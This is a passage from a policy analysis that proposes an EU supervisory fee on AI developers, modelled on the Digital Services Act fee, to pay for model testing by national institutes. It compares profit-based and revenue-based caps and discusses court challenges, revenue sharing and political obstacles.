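Copying this fee for AI would have a serious flaw. The DSA caps a company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net profit in the previous year, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. An AI developer can have enormous revenue and still make a loss because of what it spends on chips and research. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reports complaints from Meta and TikTok that the method burdens profitable firms and exempts loss-making ones.

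The table applies the same rate to the profit and then to the revenue of three invented companies.

| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Most it would pay at 0.05% of profit | Most it would pay at 0.05% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group with an AI laboratory | €300 billion | €90 billion profit | €45 million | €150 million |
| Independent frontier developer | €50 billion | €5 billion loss | €0 | €25 million |
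| Smaller European developer | €1 billion | €0.2 billion loss | €0 | €0.5 million |
| Total | | | €45 million | €175.5 million |

If the cap were based on profit, the fee would fall €31 million short of the €76 million a year needed for a testing programme on the British scale, and only the technology group would pay anything. If it were based on revenue, the Commission could cover the full cost by charging each company about 43% of its maximum. The independent developer would pay just under €11 million, or about two hours of its revenue. At its June rate, 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue would be about $25 million a year, whether or not the company made a profit.

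The technology group could fairly object that it would pay about €65 million, most of the bill, even if nearly all its revenue came from advertising. Legislators could count only revenue from AI, but then the Commission would have to work out how much of a search engine's income comes from AI. Charging by the number of users is also difficult, because many people use a model through another company's product without knowing it.

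Any such formula is likely to be challenged in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fee for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those individual decisions, but the law required a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and governments can block. The judges found no error in the duty to pay and kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

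*Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) points out that the court didn't decide whether the Commission may rely on outside companies' estimates of user numbers. By the end of March 2026, both rulings were under appeal and nine other cases about the fee were pending. Meta challenged its fee for 2024 even though it expected to pay only €11 million, according to *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (Brussels Signal, 2025). The whole formula for an AI fee should therefore be set out in the law or a delegated act before the first bill goes out.

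A fee would help mid-sized states most if the Commission shared the revenue as EMA does. EMA passes on about 40% of its revenue. The same share of €76 million would be about €30 million, enough to fund ten of the €3 million institutes. The Commission should pay for each completed test, because equal grants to all 27 countries would reward governments that hired nobody. The payment also has to cover preparation. An institute that tests eight models with a test suite that cost €1 million would need €225,000 per test to break even, more than twice the cost of running the test.

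The Commission, not the developer, would have to choose the institute. Drug companies pay the European Medicines Agency but don't choose the rapporteur, who leads the assessment of their drug. This protects the assessment better than letting a developer hire its own testing firm.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the formula. Nearly all the money would come from American companies, so a fee could trigger the tariffs that President Trump has threatened. The Commission has also been reluctant to extend such fees, and had no plans for one under its competition law for large technology platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. A fee tied to actual costs is easier to defend than a tax, especially if companies benefit when the supervisor spends less than planned. The DSA fee works this way. In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7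 million less than it had estimated, and it will take that surplus into account when estimating its 2027 costs.

About half of the surplus came from lower staff costs. The Commission recruited 80 people in 2025 to enforce the DSA, but they arrived later than planned, even though the money to pay them was already available.
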